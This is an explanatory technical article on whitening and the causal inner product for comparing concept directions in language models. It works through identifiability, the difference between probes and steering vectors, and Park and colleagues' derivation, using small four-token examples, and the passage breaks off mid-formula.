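# Whitening and the causal inner product for comparing concept directions in language models

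## Why does comparing two concept directions require a choice of inner product?

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The network represents the text as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. For example, moving the vector along one direction shifts the predicted text from male to female, and moving it along another shifts the text from English to French. The general claim is called the linear representation hypothesis.

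Researchers usually compare two concept directions by measuring the angle between them, taking a small angle as a sign that the concepts are related and a right angle as a sign that they are unrelated. The angle depends on the choice of inner product, and training does not determine which one to use. Whitening and the causal inner product are attempts to choose it using the statistics of the model's own vectors.

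The last step of the model is the easiest place to see the problem. The network turns the context x, the text so far, into an embedding λ(x). Each token y has a vector of the same size in the output layer, its unembedding γ(y). The dot product λ(x)·γ(y), which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, is the token's logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

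P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) treat context vectors and word vectors as belonging to two separate spaces, related only by the dot product of a context vector with a word vector. The two spaces are easy to mistake for one because both kinds of vector have the same number of entries, 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2.

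### Probes, steering vectors and mean differences

The oldest evidence that a concept such as male/female has a direction comes from word pairs. The difference γ("queen") − γ("king") is roughly parallel to γ("woman") − γ("man"). The direction that such pairs share is the concept's unembedding direction, γ̄.

To find a probe direction, a researcher collects passages about men and passages about women, records the activation h for each (the hidden-state vector at some layer, which at the last layer is λ), and fits a logistic regression, P(female | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weight vector w is the probe direction. A steering vector v changes the model's output. When the researcher replaces h with h + v, the model writes "queen" where it would have written "king". The mean difference Δμ is the easiest of these vectors to compute. It is the average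 activation over the female passages minus the average over the male ones, and researchers use it both to read a concept and to steer.

Nothing guarantees in advance that these vectors have anything to do with each other, a point that the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* makes its starting question. One link does follow at once from the softmax. In the ratio of two probabilities the denominators cancel, so

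log [P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x)] = λ(x)·(γ("queen") − γ("king")).

The difference between two words' unembeddings is therefore already a probe for the choice between those words. A fitted probe can still differ from this direction. Park and colleagues point out that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe fitted to detect gender could also pick up some of the difference between languages, while the word-pair direction would not.

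### Angles, covariance and whitening

An inner product assigns a number to two vectors, and it determines lengths and angles. The Euclidean inner product is the dot product. Any symmetric matrix M with uᵀMu > 0 for every nonzero u also defines an inner product, ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv. The cosine of the angle between u and v is ⟨u, v⟩ / √(⟨u, u⟩⟨v, v⟩), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at a right angle. The same two vectors can have quite different cosines under different M.

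M can be built from the covariance matrix Σ of a set of vectors. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how much two coordinates vary together. Whitening is a change of coordinates u → Vu that makes the covariance the identity matrix, VΣVᵀ = I, so the vectors have the same variance in every direction.

Many matrices V whiten the cloud. If V does, so does QV for any rotation or reflection Q, because QIQᵀ = I, and any two whitening matrices differ by exactly such a Q. They all give the same angles, because every whitening matrix satisfies VᵀV = Σ⁻¹, and so (Vu)·(Vv) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v. Taking Euclidean angles after whitening is therefore the same as taking angles with M = Σ⁻¹ in the original coordinates.

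### What training leaves open

Now replace every unembedding by g(y) = Aγ(y) + β and every embedding by l(x) = A⁻ᵀλ(x), where A is any invertible matrix, A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of its inverse, and β is any fixed vector. The new logit is

l(x)·g(y) = λ(x)ᵀA⁻¹(Aγ(y) + β) = λ(x)·γ(y) + λ(x)ᵀA⁻¹β.

The last term depends on the context but is the same for every token, so it multiplies the numerator and each term of the denominator by the same factor, which cancels. Every probability is therefore unchanged, and so is the training loss, which depends on these vectors only through the probabilities. But each concept direction γ̄ has become Aγ̄, and a general A changes the angles between these directions.

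We can see the size of the effect with a vocabulary of four words in two dimensions. Let A send (a, b) to (a + 3b, b). Then A⁻ᵀ sends (p, q) to (p, q − 3p), and the context vector λ = (2, 1) becomes l = (2, −5).

| Word | γ | Logit, λ = (2, 1) | g = Aγ | Logit, l = (2, −5) | Probability in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 3% |
| queen | (1, 0) | 2 | (1, 0) | 2 | 24% |
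| roi | (0, 1) | 1 | (3, 1) | 1 | 9% |
| reine | (1, 1) | 3 | (4, 1) | 3 | 64% |

No test of the model's outputs could distinguish these versions, but the angle between the two concept directions differs. In the first version, male→female is (1, 0) and English→French is (0, 1), so they are at a right angle. In the second, male→female is still (1, 0) but English→French is (3, 1), so their cosine is 0.95 and the angle is about 18 degrees. Replacing the 3 with −3 would make the cosine −0.95, and a suitable number in its place can give any cosine strictly between −1 and 1.

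The whitened cosine is 0 both before and after the transformation A, because the covariance of the four unembeddings changes from Σ to AΣAᵀ along with the vectors, and (Au)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v. This invariance is a good reason to consider inverse covariances, but it does not determine which inner product to use. The inverse of a covariance that weights words by their frequency is also invariant, as is the covariance of the embeddings when applied to word directions without inversion. Choosing among them requires a further principle, such as the requirement of Park and colleagues that concepts which can vary freely of each other be orthogonal.

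Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that, under a mild condition, these linear changes are the only ones that leave the probabilities unchanged, for a family of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. If two models give equal probabilities, they give equal log-ratios for every pair of tokens, so the dot product of the embedding with the difference of the two unembeddings is equal in both. The mild condition is that there are d pairs of tokens, where d is the dimension, whose unembedding differences are linearly independent in each model. Stacking these differences as the columns of a matrix, L′ for one model and L\* for the other, gives L′ᵀλ′(x) = L\*ᵀλ\*(x) for every context x. Inverting L′ᵀ then gives λ′(x) as one fixed matrix times λ\*(x).

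*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops that condition. When the vectors do not span the whole space, two models with the same output distribution only have to match, up to an invertible linear map, on the part that contributes to the dot product. The rest can differ without limit. Within the matching part, some properties hold in all equivalent models or in none, such as whether a linear probe on the context's embedding can recover the model's answer to an appended question like "Is the text written in English?". Word differences that are parallel in one model are also parallel in the others, but only within that part.

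The output distribution therefore determines whether two directions are parallel and whether one can read a concept with a linear score, but not lengths, right angles, nearest neighbours or orthogonal projections. Both theorems assume that the models have exactly equal output distributions, while separately trained models have only approximately equal ones.

Similar reasoning applies at earlier layers. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) describes the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Because layers do this through linear maps, one could transform the stream by any full-rank matrix, adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate, and get the same function in different coordinates. Normalisation layers complicate this argument, as discussed below.

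### A probe is a function, a steering vector is a displacement

The change of coordinates also affects probes and steering vectors differently. A probe with weights w gives an activation λ the score w·λ. When λ becomes A⁻ᵀλ, the weights must become Aw to keep the score the same, since (Aw)ᵀA⁻ᵀλ = wᵀλ, so probes transform like unembeddings. A steering vector v is the difference between two activations, so it becomes A⁻ᵀv, transforming like an embedding. The same is true of mean differences.

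A common recipe ignores this and adds the probe direction itself to the activation. In the four-word model, the male/female probe is w = (1, 0). Adding it to λ = (2, 1) gives (3, 1), which raises the probability of a female word from 88% to 95% and leaves the probability of a French word at 73%. In the second version, the probe Aw is also (1, 0), and adding it to l = (2, −5) gives (3, −5). The probability of a female word again rises to 95%, but that of a French word rises to 98%. Although the two models have identical outputs, the recipe changes only gender in the first and both gender and language in the second. Adding A⁻ᵀ(1, 0) = (1, −3) in the second version would have left the probability of a French word unchanged.

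Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call the recipe a type mismatch, legitimate only if the geometry is Euclidean. The reverse mismatch occurs when a researcher uses a displacement as a probe, for example by scoring texts by their dot product with the mean difference between embeddings of "he is the" and "she is the".

An inner product with matrix M on the word side converts a word direction or probe γ̄ into a displacement of embeddings, Mγ̄, and M⁻¹ converts it back. Using the vector unchanged amounts to choosing M = I. In the second version of the example, Σ⁻¹ sends (1, 0) to a multiple of (1, −3), the displacement that changes gender alone. This works because the four words form a balanced grid, in which gender and language are uncorrelated. On the activation side, the classical Fisher discriminant uses an inverse covariance of activations to make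 the reverse conversion, from a mean difference to a probe.

### Where Euclidean coordinates do enter

The argument so far covers only the probabilities and the loss. Training also involves a random starting point, an optimiser and usually a penalty on large weights, and the model has normalisation layers. Each of these can depend on Euclidean lengths, so ordinary coordinates may carry information that the loss alone would not produce.

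The penalty, weight decay, is the simplest case. In the example, the squared lengths of the four unembeddings add up to 4 in the first version and 28 in the second, and the squared length of the context vector rises from 5 to 29, so a penalty on squared lengths would favour the first version. But the effect depends on the form of the penalty. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) compares two squared penalties in matrix factorisation, a simpler relative of the softmax model. Only one of them leaves the scale of each coordinate free, which makes the resulting cosines arbitrary.

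Gradient descent depends on Euclidean lengths even without a penalty. Taking a gradient step on g = Aγ and converting it back to γ multiplies the original step by (AᵀA)⁻¹, so the two versions follow the same path only if A is a rotation or reflection. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) proved that, for a simplified part of the next-token problem, gradient descent drives the cosine between a concept's embedding difference and its unembedding difference towards 1. The proof assumes that the vectors start out mutually orthogonal and equally long, which is roughly true of random starts in high dimensions. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between the two differences was between 0.97 and 0.99. If the same alignment held in language models, a probe could also serve as a steering vector without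 conversion, but Jiang and colleagues warn that their conditions can fail there.

Normalisation also narrows the freedom. RMSNorm, which is widely used, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. This commutes with rotations but not with stretches. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that cosines are no longer arbitrary once training constrains embeddings to the unit sphere. Language models typically restore some of the freedom by multiplying each normalised coordinate by a learned gain. If the output layer shares no weights with the input, tripling one gain in the final layer and dividing the matching entry of every unembedding by three leaves the model's computation unchanged. But the word directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were at right angles, can then have a cosine of −0.8.

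Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, scales each parameter's step by that parameter's recent gradients, so its path also depends on the coordinate axes. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) points out that two transformers which differ only by a rotation of the residual stream remain equivalent during training with plain stochastic gradient descent, but not with Adam. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, observed the same inside attention heads: two copies that began as the same function diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query–key products were 56% apart in relative distance. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains a 124-million-parameter transformer less well after a random rotation of its parameters. Elhage and colleagues had earlier found that in a 200-million-parameter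 model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual-stream coordinates in a typical layer take extreme values. They ruled out layer normalisation as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding error, and tentatively attributed the extreme values to Adam. These findings are evidence that single axes can be special, but because rotations preserve angles, they provide little evidence about whether Euclidean cosines track meaning.

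The word directions of trained models provide more direct but mixed evidence. Park and colleagues (2024) report that in LLaMA-2, most concepts that can vary independently have nearly orthogonal directions even under the Euclidean inner product. They suggest that initialisation or some implicit effect of training favours unembeddings with nearly equal spread in all directions, in which case whitening would change few angles. In Gemma-2B, the Euclidean inner product did not capture the semantic structure. They suggest this may be because the model uses one table of vectors for both input and output tokens.

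## How is the causal inner product defined and derived?

Requiring freely varying concepts to be orthogonal takes an exact definition of a concept and of when two concepts vary freely. Park and colleagues gave these definitions in the ICML 2024 version of their paper and used them to derive a formula for the inner product that uses only the model's unembeddings. The derivation also makes assumptions about the vocabulary, which are harder to satisfy than one would expect from the formula.

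### Concepts as pairs of words

Park and colleagues define a concept as anything about the output that can change while everything else stays the same. They model it as a hidden variable W with two values, 0 and 1, which depends on the context and influences the next word. They specify it by its counterfactual pairs, words Y(0) and Y(1) that differ only in the value of W, such as "king" and "queen" for male→female. They assume that the output word alone determines W, so "king" always means male.

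Definition 2.1 makes the idea of a shared direction exact: γ̄_W is the unembedding direction of W if every counterfactual pair satisfies

γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = αγ̄_W for some α > 0.

The number α can differ from pair to pair, so the definition fixes the direction of γ̄_W but not its length. Because α must be positive, the sign also matters, so if γ̄_W represents male→female, then −γ̄_W represents female→male.

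Two concepts W and Z are causally separable if the output Y(w, z) is well defined for all four combinations of their values. Gender and language are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English→French and English→Russian are not, because they cannot vary independently. Neither are verb tense and noun plurality, because they apply to different kinds of words.

The idea of causal separability comes from image generation. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, required that an image split into a part that depends on one concept, a part that depends on the other, and a remainder that depends on neither. Sex and species fail this test because male deer have antlers and men do not, so no part of the picture shows sex independently of species. The paper's editing method failed on this example.

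The definition for language models is easier to satisfy. "Man", "woman", "stag" and "doe" cover all four combinations of sex and species, so the two concepts count as causally separable. The difficulty returns in Definition 2.1, which requires γ("doe") − γ("stag") to be parallel to γ("woman") − γ("man").

The differences between real word pairs are only roughly parallel, so Park and colleagues estimate γ̄_W by averaging them over all available pairs. They then compare each pair with the average of the others. In LLaMA-2, the pairs aligned with this average much better than random word pairs for 26 of 27 concepts. The exception was thing→part, with pairs such as ("bus", "seats"). Marinov, Sharma and colleagues ran the same test on 28 pairs of languages in *When Language Representations Interact* (2026). In Qwen3-4B, English–French and German–English had clear common directions, while the alignment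 for Dutch–Swedish was weaker but still better than chance.

Under Definition 3.1, a causal inner product is any inner product on differences of unembeddings for which ⟨γ̄_W, γ̄_Z⟩ = 0 whenever W and Z are causally separable. The definition does not constrain the angle between concepts that are not causally separable.

### An example with four tokens

Take a vocabulary of four tokens in two dimensions, with unembeddings

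γ = g(1, 0) + l(1, 1),

where g is −1 for male and 1 for female, and l is −1 for English and 1 for French.

| Word | g | l | γ | (1, −1)·γ | (0, 1)·γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | −1 | −1 | (−2, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| queen | 1 | −1 | (0, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| roi | −1 | 1 | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| reine | 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Both gender pairs differ by (2, 0) and both language pairs by (2, 2), so Definition 2.1 holds exactly. The male→female direction is (1, 0) and the English→French direction is (1, 1). Their Euclidean cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is not zero, so the Euclidean inner product is not a causal inner product for this model.

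The four vectors average to zero, and their covariance matrix Cov(γ) has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying the language direction (1, 1) by the inverse gives (0, 1), whose dot product with the gender direction (1, 0) is 0. Using M = Cov(γ)⁻¹ makes the two separable concepts orthogonal, although calculating M did not require knowing which words were male or French.

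### Deriving the formula

Park and colleagues consider it infeasible to find M by measuring the directions of many concepts and solving for a matrix that makes the separable ones orthogonal, because this would take too many concepts and each direction is hard to estimate. They look instead for a property of the whole vocabulary that reflects separability. For example, if we draw a word at random and learn that it is French, we learn little about whether it refers to a man or a woman.

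To state this precisely, they use embedding directions. The embedding direction λ̄_W is the displacement of the context vector that makes W = 1 more likely and leaves every causally separable concept unchanged. By the log-ratio formula given earlier, adding λ̄_W to a context vector changes the log-ratio of two words by λ̄_W·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)). So the embedding direction must satisfy

λ̄_W·γ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_W·γ̄_Z = 0 for every Z separable from W,

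which is the content of Lemma 2.4. The dot product λ̄_W·γ(y) then acts as a score for how strongly token y expresses W. In the four-token example the embedding directions are (1, −1) and (0, 1), and the last two columns of the table show that their scores recover g and l.

Assumption 3.3 is that, for a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, the scores λ̄_W·γ and λ̄_Z·γ of two causally separable concepts W and Z are statistically independent.

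Theorem 3.4 supposes that a causal inner product exists, with matrix M. It also supposes that there are d concepts W₁, …, W_d, where d is the dimension, such that any two of them are causally separable and their directions form a basis of the space. Scale each direction so that ⟨γ̄_i, γ̄_i⟩ = 1, and let G be the matrix with these directions as its columns. Since different columns are orthogonal under M,

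GᵀMG = I.

The columns form a basis, so G has an inverse. Multiplying by it on both sides gives M = G⁻ᵀG⁻¹, and therefore

M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.

The vector Mγ̄_i has a dot product of 1 with γ̄_i and 0 with every other column of G. These are the conditions of Lemma 2.4, and only one direction satisfies them because the columns form a basis. So Mγ̄_i is the embedding direction of W_i, which is why the inner product can turn word directions into steering directions.

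The vocabulary now enters. The scores of a random token on W_i and W_j are γ̄_iᵀMγ and γ̄_jᵀMγ, and under Assumption 3.3 their covariance is zero:

γ̄_iᵀM Cov(γ) Mγ̄_j = 0 for i ≠ j.

In matrix form, GᵀM Cov(γ) MG is diagonal. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the scores, which are positive, so we can write the matrix as D⁻¹ for some diagonal D with positive entries. Since MG = G⁻ᵀ, this becomes G⁻¹Cov(γ)G⁻ᵀ = D⁻¹, or

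Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ.

If D is the identity matrix, the right-hand side is GGᵀ, which is M⁻¹. Hence M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, and

⟨γ̄, γ̄′⟩ = γ̄ᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄′.

The proof uses independence only to get a covariance of zero, so uncorrelated scores are enough.

### The free matrix D

The theorem leaves D undetermined. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and making d directions orthogonal imposes d(d − 1)/2 conditions, so d numbers remain to be chosen (4,096 for LLaMA-2). Park and colleagues write that they have no principle for choosing a unique D, and they set D to the identity matrix in their experiments.

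Each entry of D sets the unit of length for one concept. In the four-token example, every causal inner product has the form

⟨u, v⟩ = s₁(a·u)(a·v) + s₂(b·u)(b·v), with a = (1, −1) and b = (0, 1),

where s₁ and s₂ are any positive numbers. The gender and language directions are orthogonal for all of them. But consider the direction from "king" to "reine", (2, 1), which changes both gender and language. Its cosine with male→female is √(s₁/(s₁ + s₂)). That is 0.71 if the two numbers are equal, 0.95 if s₁ is nine times s₂, and 0.32 if s₂ is nine times s₁. All three inner products satisfy Definition 3.1 equally well.

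Right angles between the separable concepts in the basis therefore do not depend on D, but other angles generally do. For example, English→French and French→German are not separable because they share a language. The theory does not determine the angle between them, so a cosine of 0.5 would partly reflect the choice of D.

The advantage of D = I is that one can compute M without knowing any concept directions. Given only the covariance matrix, any G = Cov(γ)^½QD^½, with Q a rotation, satisfies Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ. It leads to

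M⁻¹ = Cov(γ)^½ QDQᵀ Cov(γ)^½,

and Q drops out for every rotation only if all the entries of D are equal. With any other D, a researcher would need the concept directions first, which is the difficulty that the formula was meant to avoid.

The convenient choice D = I also gives more weight to concepts that few tokens express, whether or not those concepts matter more to the model. Suppose every token in a large vocabulary has a language score of ±1, but only one token in a hundred has a gender score of ±1 and the rest have 0. If both scores are balanced and uncorrelated, the variance is 1 for language and 0.01 for gender. After whitening, a step from English to French has length 2, and a step from male to female has length 20. The cosine between king→reine and male→female becomes 0.995.

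### What Assumption 3.3 demands of the vocabulary

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, break many words into pieces. LLaMA-2's tokenizer splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the model has no unembedding for the whole word. If "reine" is split in the four-token example and we ignore the pieces, the other three vectors stay the same, so the gender direction is still (1, 0) and the language direction is still (1, 1). But the covariance matrix becomes 4/9 times the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse is 3/4 times the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). The inner product of the two directions is 3/4, and that of each direction with itself is 3/2, so the whitened cosine is 0.5.

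Among the three words, gender and language have become dependent because the only French word is male. The correlation between g and l is −0.5. In two dimensions, the whitened cosine is the negative of this correlation. In more dimensions, the cosine is the negative of the partial correlation, which is the correlation left after adjusting linearly for all the other coordinates.

Three tokens are an extreme case because whitening turns any three points in a plane into an equilateral triangle, unless they lie on a line. The cosine would therefore have been 0.5 whatever the words meant. Strictly, gender and language are also no longer separable, since no token represents the fourth combination.

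A slightly larger vocabulary avoids both problems. It keeps "king", "queen" and "roi", adds "man", "woman", "homme" and "femme", and has a third dimension that distinguishes royal words from common ones. The four common words make gender and language separable again, but the whitened cosine between them is 0.2. It falls to 0 only if "reine" is added back. Causal separability requires a word for each combination of gender and language, while Assumption 3.3 also restricts how many words there are of each kind. If every token were either male or female and either English or French, the share of female tokens would have to be the same in both languages.

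Most tokens have no gender. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues distinguish counterfactual pairs such as ("father", "mother") from neutral tokens such as "friend", which changing the output's gender should not affect. Neutral tokens don't distort the covariance if their gender score equals the vocabulary's average. But suppose that four neutral English words, each with a gender score of −0.5, join the original four tokens. English tokens are now slightly male on average, and the whitened cosine becomes −0.19. A real vocabulary also contains digits, punctuation, fragments of code and pieces of words, which all contribute to the covariance.

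Drawing tokens uniformly matters for the same reason. Park and colleagues note that separable concepts may be correlated in ordinary text, and give the example of French text that is disproportionately about men. If English and French were equally common, English text used "king" and "queen" equally often, and French text used "roi" three times as often as "reine", a covariance weighted by frequency would give a cosine of 0.26 between the language and gender directions instead of 0. A uniform draw avoids this, but gives a rare word fragment the same weight as "the".

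Park and colleagues ran what they call a sanity check on LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens. They plotted each token's scores on two concepts and found the scores uncorrelated for a separable pair and correlated for a pair that is not separable. But they computed the scores from λ̄_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W, and with that choice the covariance of the two scores is

γ̄_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹ Cov(γ) Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_Z = γ̄_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_Z,

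which is the causal inner product itself. The plot therefore shows the angle between the two concepts in another form, and it is not independent evidence for the assumption. A separate test would take the embedding directions from pairs of prompts, such as "He is the" and "She is the". Park and colleagues point out that prompts which differ in exactly one concept are hard to find.

### Are there enough separable concepts?

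Theorem 3.4 requires d mutually separable concepts whose directions span the space. LLaMA-2 would need 4,096 such concepts, and each of their more than eight million pairs would need a complete set of four words. A word can belong to many sets, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is very unlikely to supply them all. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts, many of which are not separable from one another. Two of their examples, verb tense and noun plurality, are not separable, so the basis cannot contain both, and the direction of whichever is left out would have to be a combination of the directions in the basis.

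A causal inner product also could not exist if a model had d + 1 mutually separable concepts, each with its own direction, in d dimensions, because at most d nonzero vectors can be mutually orthogonal there. Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, adopt the common view that the possible concepts far outnumber a model's dimensions. This suggests that orthogonality holds at best approximately, though it does not refute the theorem's premise, because most of these concepts may not be separable from each other.

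The formula can also work with fewer than d concepts. Suppose a model has k mutually separable concepts whose scores are uncorrelated, and all the remaining variation in the unembeddings lies in a complementary subspace and is uncorrelated with those scores. The inverse covariance then makes the k directions orthogonal. This version doesn't require thousands of nameable concepts, but it makes a stronger assumption about the vocabulary, because the k concepts must also be uncorrelated with all the unnamed variation. Observing orthogonality is not enough to establish this condition, since, as Marinov and colleagues warn, whitening in high dimensions can also produce it.

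### Single tokens and ambiguous pairs

The definitions also require every word in a pair to be a single token, which limits the data for each concept. After discarding words that split into several tokens, Park and colleagues had 63 pairs for singular→plural and 11 for male→female, but only 5 for adjectives with and without "un-" and 4 for pronoun→possessive. Marinov and colleagues likewise kept only translations that are single tokens in both languages. They describe these as approximate counterfactual pairs, a practical substitute for pairs that differ only in language.

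Discarding pairs does not help with tokens that are both a word and a piece of other words. The French words "bas" (low) and "est" (east) are also pieces of "basalt" and "estuary" in LLaMA-2, so each has a single unembedding for both uses. Park and colleagues say this adds a lot of noise to their results that they could not remove. Discarding a pair also leaves the covariance matrix unchanged, so it still includes the pieces of the split words but not the words themselves.

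Many concepts have no suitable pairs. Valois and colleagues found that, for most of the models they examined, single-token words make up less than 1% of the entries in the Open Multilingual WordNet, a large multilingual dictionary. They give the example of "vegetarian", a concept that only multi-token words such as "meatless" and "herbivore" express. They therefore represent a word as an ordered sequence of its tokens' unembeddings and extend the whitening by the inverse covariance to these sequences.

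Pairs of words, even longer ones, cannot capture concepts that belong to whole statements, such as truthfulness. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) give the example "The earth is flat", which is untrue although no single token in it is untruthful. They instead use pairs of prompts and take the difference in the model's activations. One version of their method still measures the length of these differences with the covariance of the unembeddings, which treats every token in the vocabulary as equally likely.

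Nguyen and Leng also object that a pair of words need not identify one concept. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, first letter and rank in a pack of cards. Averaging over pairs helps when the extra differences vary, as they do here because "man" and "woman" don't show the same change of letter or rank, but it does not remove a difference that most pairs share. If the female word is usually rarer, the average direction will mix rarity with gender, and the inverse covariance cannot separate them. In the original four-token example, where Assumption 3.3 holds exactly, adding 0.3 times the language direction to the gender direction gives a whitened cosine of 0.29 with language instead of 0.

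## How do embedding-side and unembedding-side directions relate?

The main practical use of the causal inner product is to convert a direction found from word pairs into a steering vector. Park and colleagues justify this conversion by proving that the unembedding direction γ̄ can be used to read a concept from a context, that the embedding direction λ̄ changes the concept, and that a causal inner product maps γ̄ to λ̄. The proofs are short, and they help show how much we can conclude from the experiments on LLaMA-2.

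### Why γ̄ acts as a probe

Theorem 2.2 says that for every context vector λ and every counterfactual pair of a concept W,

log [P(Y(1) | λ) / P(Y(0) | λ)] = α λ·γ̄_W, with α > 0.

The left-hand side equals λ·(γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0))) by the log-ratio formula, and this difference of unembeddings is αγ̄_W by Definition 2.1. The number α depends on the pair, so in the same context the log-odds of "queen" over "king" can be larger than those of "reine" over "roi". But the single direction γ̄_W gives the log-odds for all the pairs, up to the positive factor α.

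In the four-token example of the previous section, "king" is (−2, −1), "queen" is (0, −1), "roi" is (0, 1) and "reine" is (2, 1). The gender direction is (1, 0) and the language direction is (1, 1). For a context vector (a, b), the log-odds of a female word against its male counterpart are 2a, and the log-odds of a French word against its English counterpart are 2a + 2b.

The theorem pairs a word direction with a context vector. The softmax already fixes the dot product between those two spaces, so the theorem doesn't involve choosing an inner product.

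### Why λ̄ acts as a steering vector

Park and colleagues define the embedding direction by comparing contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Call their vectors λ₀ and λ₁. Definition 2.3 requires W = 1 to be more likely under λ₁, and for every concept Z that is causally separable from W it requires

P(W, Z | λ₁) / P(W, Z | λ₀) = P(W | λ₁) / P(W | λ₀).

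Rearranging gives P(Z | W, λ₁) = P(Z | W, λ₀). Among male words, for example, the share that is French must be the same in both contexts. If all the differences λ₁ − λ₀ that meet these conditions point in the same direction, that direction is λ̄_W.

Lemma 2.4, which the previous section used to derive the inner product, restates the definition as λ̄_W·γ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_W·γ̄_Z = 0. The proof uses one set of four words at a time. If the word is male, it must be "king" or "roi", and the condition on Z requires the log-odds between these two to be the same in both contexts. By Theorem 2.2, the log-odds differ between the contexts by α(λ₁ − λ₀)·γ̄_Z, so this quantity must be zero. The same step applied to "king" and "queen" shows that the product with γ̄_W is positive.

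The converse requires d − 1 concepts that are separable from W and whose directions, together with γ̄_W, form a basis. Requiring λ̄_W to have zero dot product with those d − 1 independent directions restricts it to a line through the origin, and the condition λ̄_W·γ̄_W > 0 determines which way λ̄_W points along it.

Theorem 2.5 follows by putting λ + cλ̄_W into Theorem 2.2. The log-odds for Z become

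αλ·γ̄_Z + αc λ̄_W·γ̄_Z = αλ·γ̄_Z,

so they do not depend on c. The log-odds for W gain the term αc λ̄_W·γ̄_W, which grows steadily with c.

We can check this in the four-token example, where the embedding direction for gender is (1, −1). We start from the context vector (−0.5, 0), which favours "king", and add either γ̄ or λ̄.

| Word | Before | After adding γ̄ = (1, 0) | After adding λ̄ = (1, −1) |
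|---|---|---|---|
| king | 53% | 7% | 20% |
| queen | 20% | 20% | 53% |
| roi | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| reine | 7% | 53% | 20% |

Adding either γ̄ or λ̄ raises the log-odds of a female word by 2. Adding γ̄ also raises the log-odds of a French word by 2, so the most likely word becomes "reine". Adding λ̄ does not change the log-odds of a French word, so the most likely word becomes "queen". The two vectors are 45 degrees apart.

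Theorem 2.5 guarantees that steering preserves the odds within each pair, but the total probability of French can still change. Suppose the vocabulary also contains a neutral English word, "friend", with the vector (−1, −1). Adding 2λ̄ to the same starting context leaves the odds of "roi" against "king" unchanged, but the total probability of the two French words rises from 20% to 23%. The French total rises because steering makes "queen" and "reine" much more likely, which lowers the probability of "friend" from 24% to 13%, and "friend" counts only toward the English total. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues replace the fixed conversion with one that depends on the context, as discussed below.

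### Mapping γ̄ to λ̄

If M is the matrix of a causal inner product, then Mγ̄_W points along λ̄_W (Theorem 3.2). The proof repeats a step from the derivation of the formula. Since γ̄_WᵀMγ̄_W is positive and γ̄_WᵀMγ̄_Z is zero for any concept Z separable from W, Mγ̄_W meets the two conditions of Lemma 2.4. By the converse half of the lemma, no other direction meets both. This last step requires d − 1 concepts that are separable from W, but unlike the formula for the inverse covariance, it does not require them to be separable from one another.

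With M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the choice derived in the previous section, the conversion is

λ̄_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W.

In the example, it turns the gender direction (1, 0) into (1, −1), as it should.

The undetermined matrix D matters less here than it did for angles. Every causal inner product in the example maps the gender direction to a positive multiple of (1, −1), so D changes only the length of the gender steering vector. For directions that mix the basis concepts, D can also change the steering vector's direction. For example, the direction from "king" to "reine" maps to (s₁, s₂ − s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the free scales for gender and language.

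In whitened coordinates, a concept's embedding-side and unembedding-side directions are equal. The word direction γ̄ becomes Cov(γ)^−½γ̄, and the context displacement λ̄ becomes Cov(γ)^½λ̄, which is the same vector because λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄. In the example, both whitened gender directions are (2, −1)/√5.

The formula also has a property that requires no assumptions about concepts. Adding a vector v to the context changes the logit of token y by v·γ(y), so the variance of these changes over the whole vocabulary is vᵀCov(γ)v. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

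(γ̄·v)² ≤ (γ̄ᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄)(vᵀCov(γ)v),

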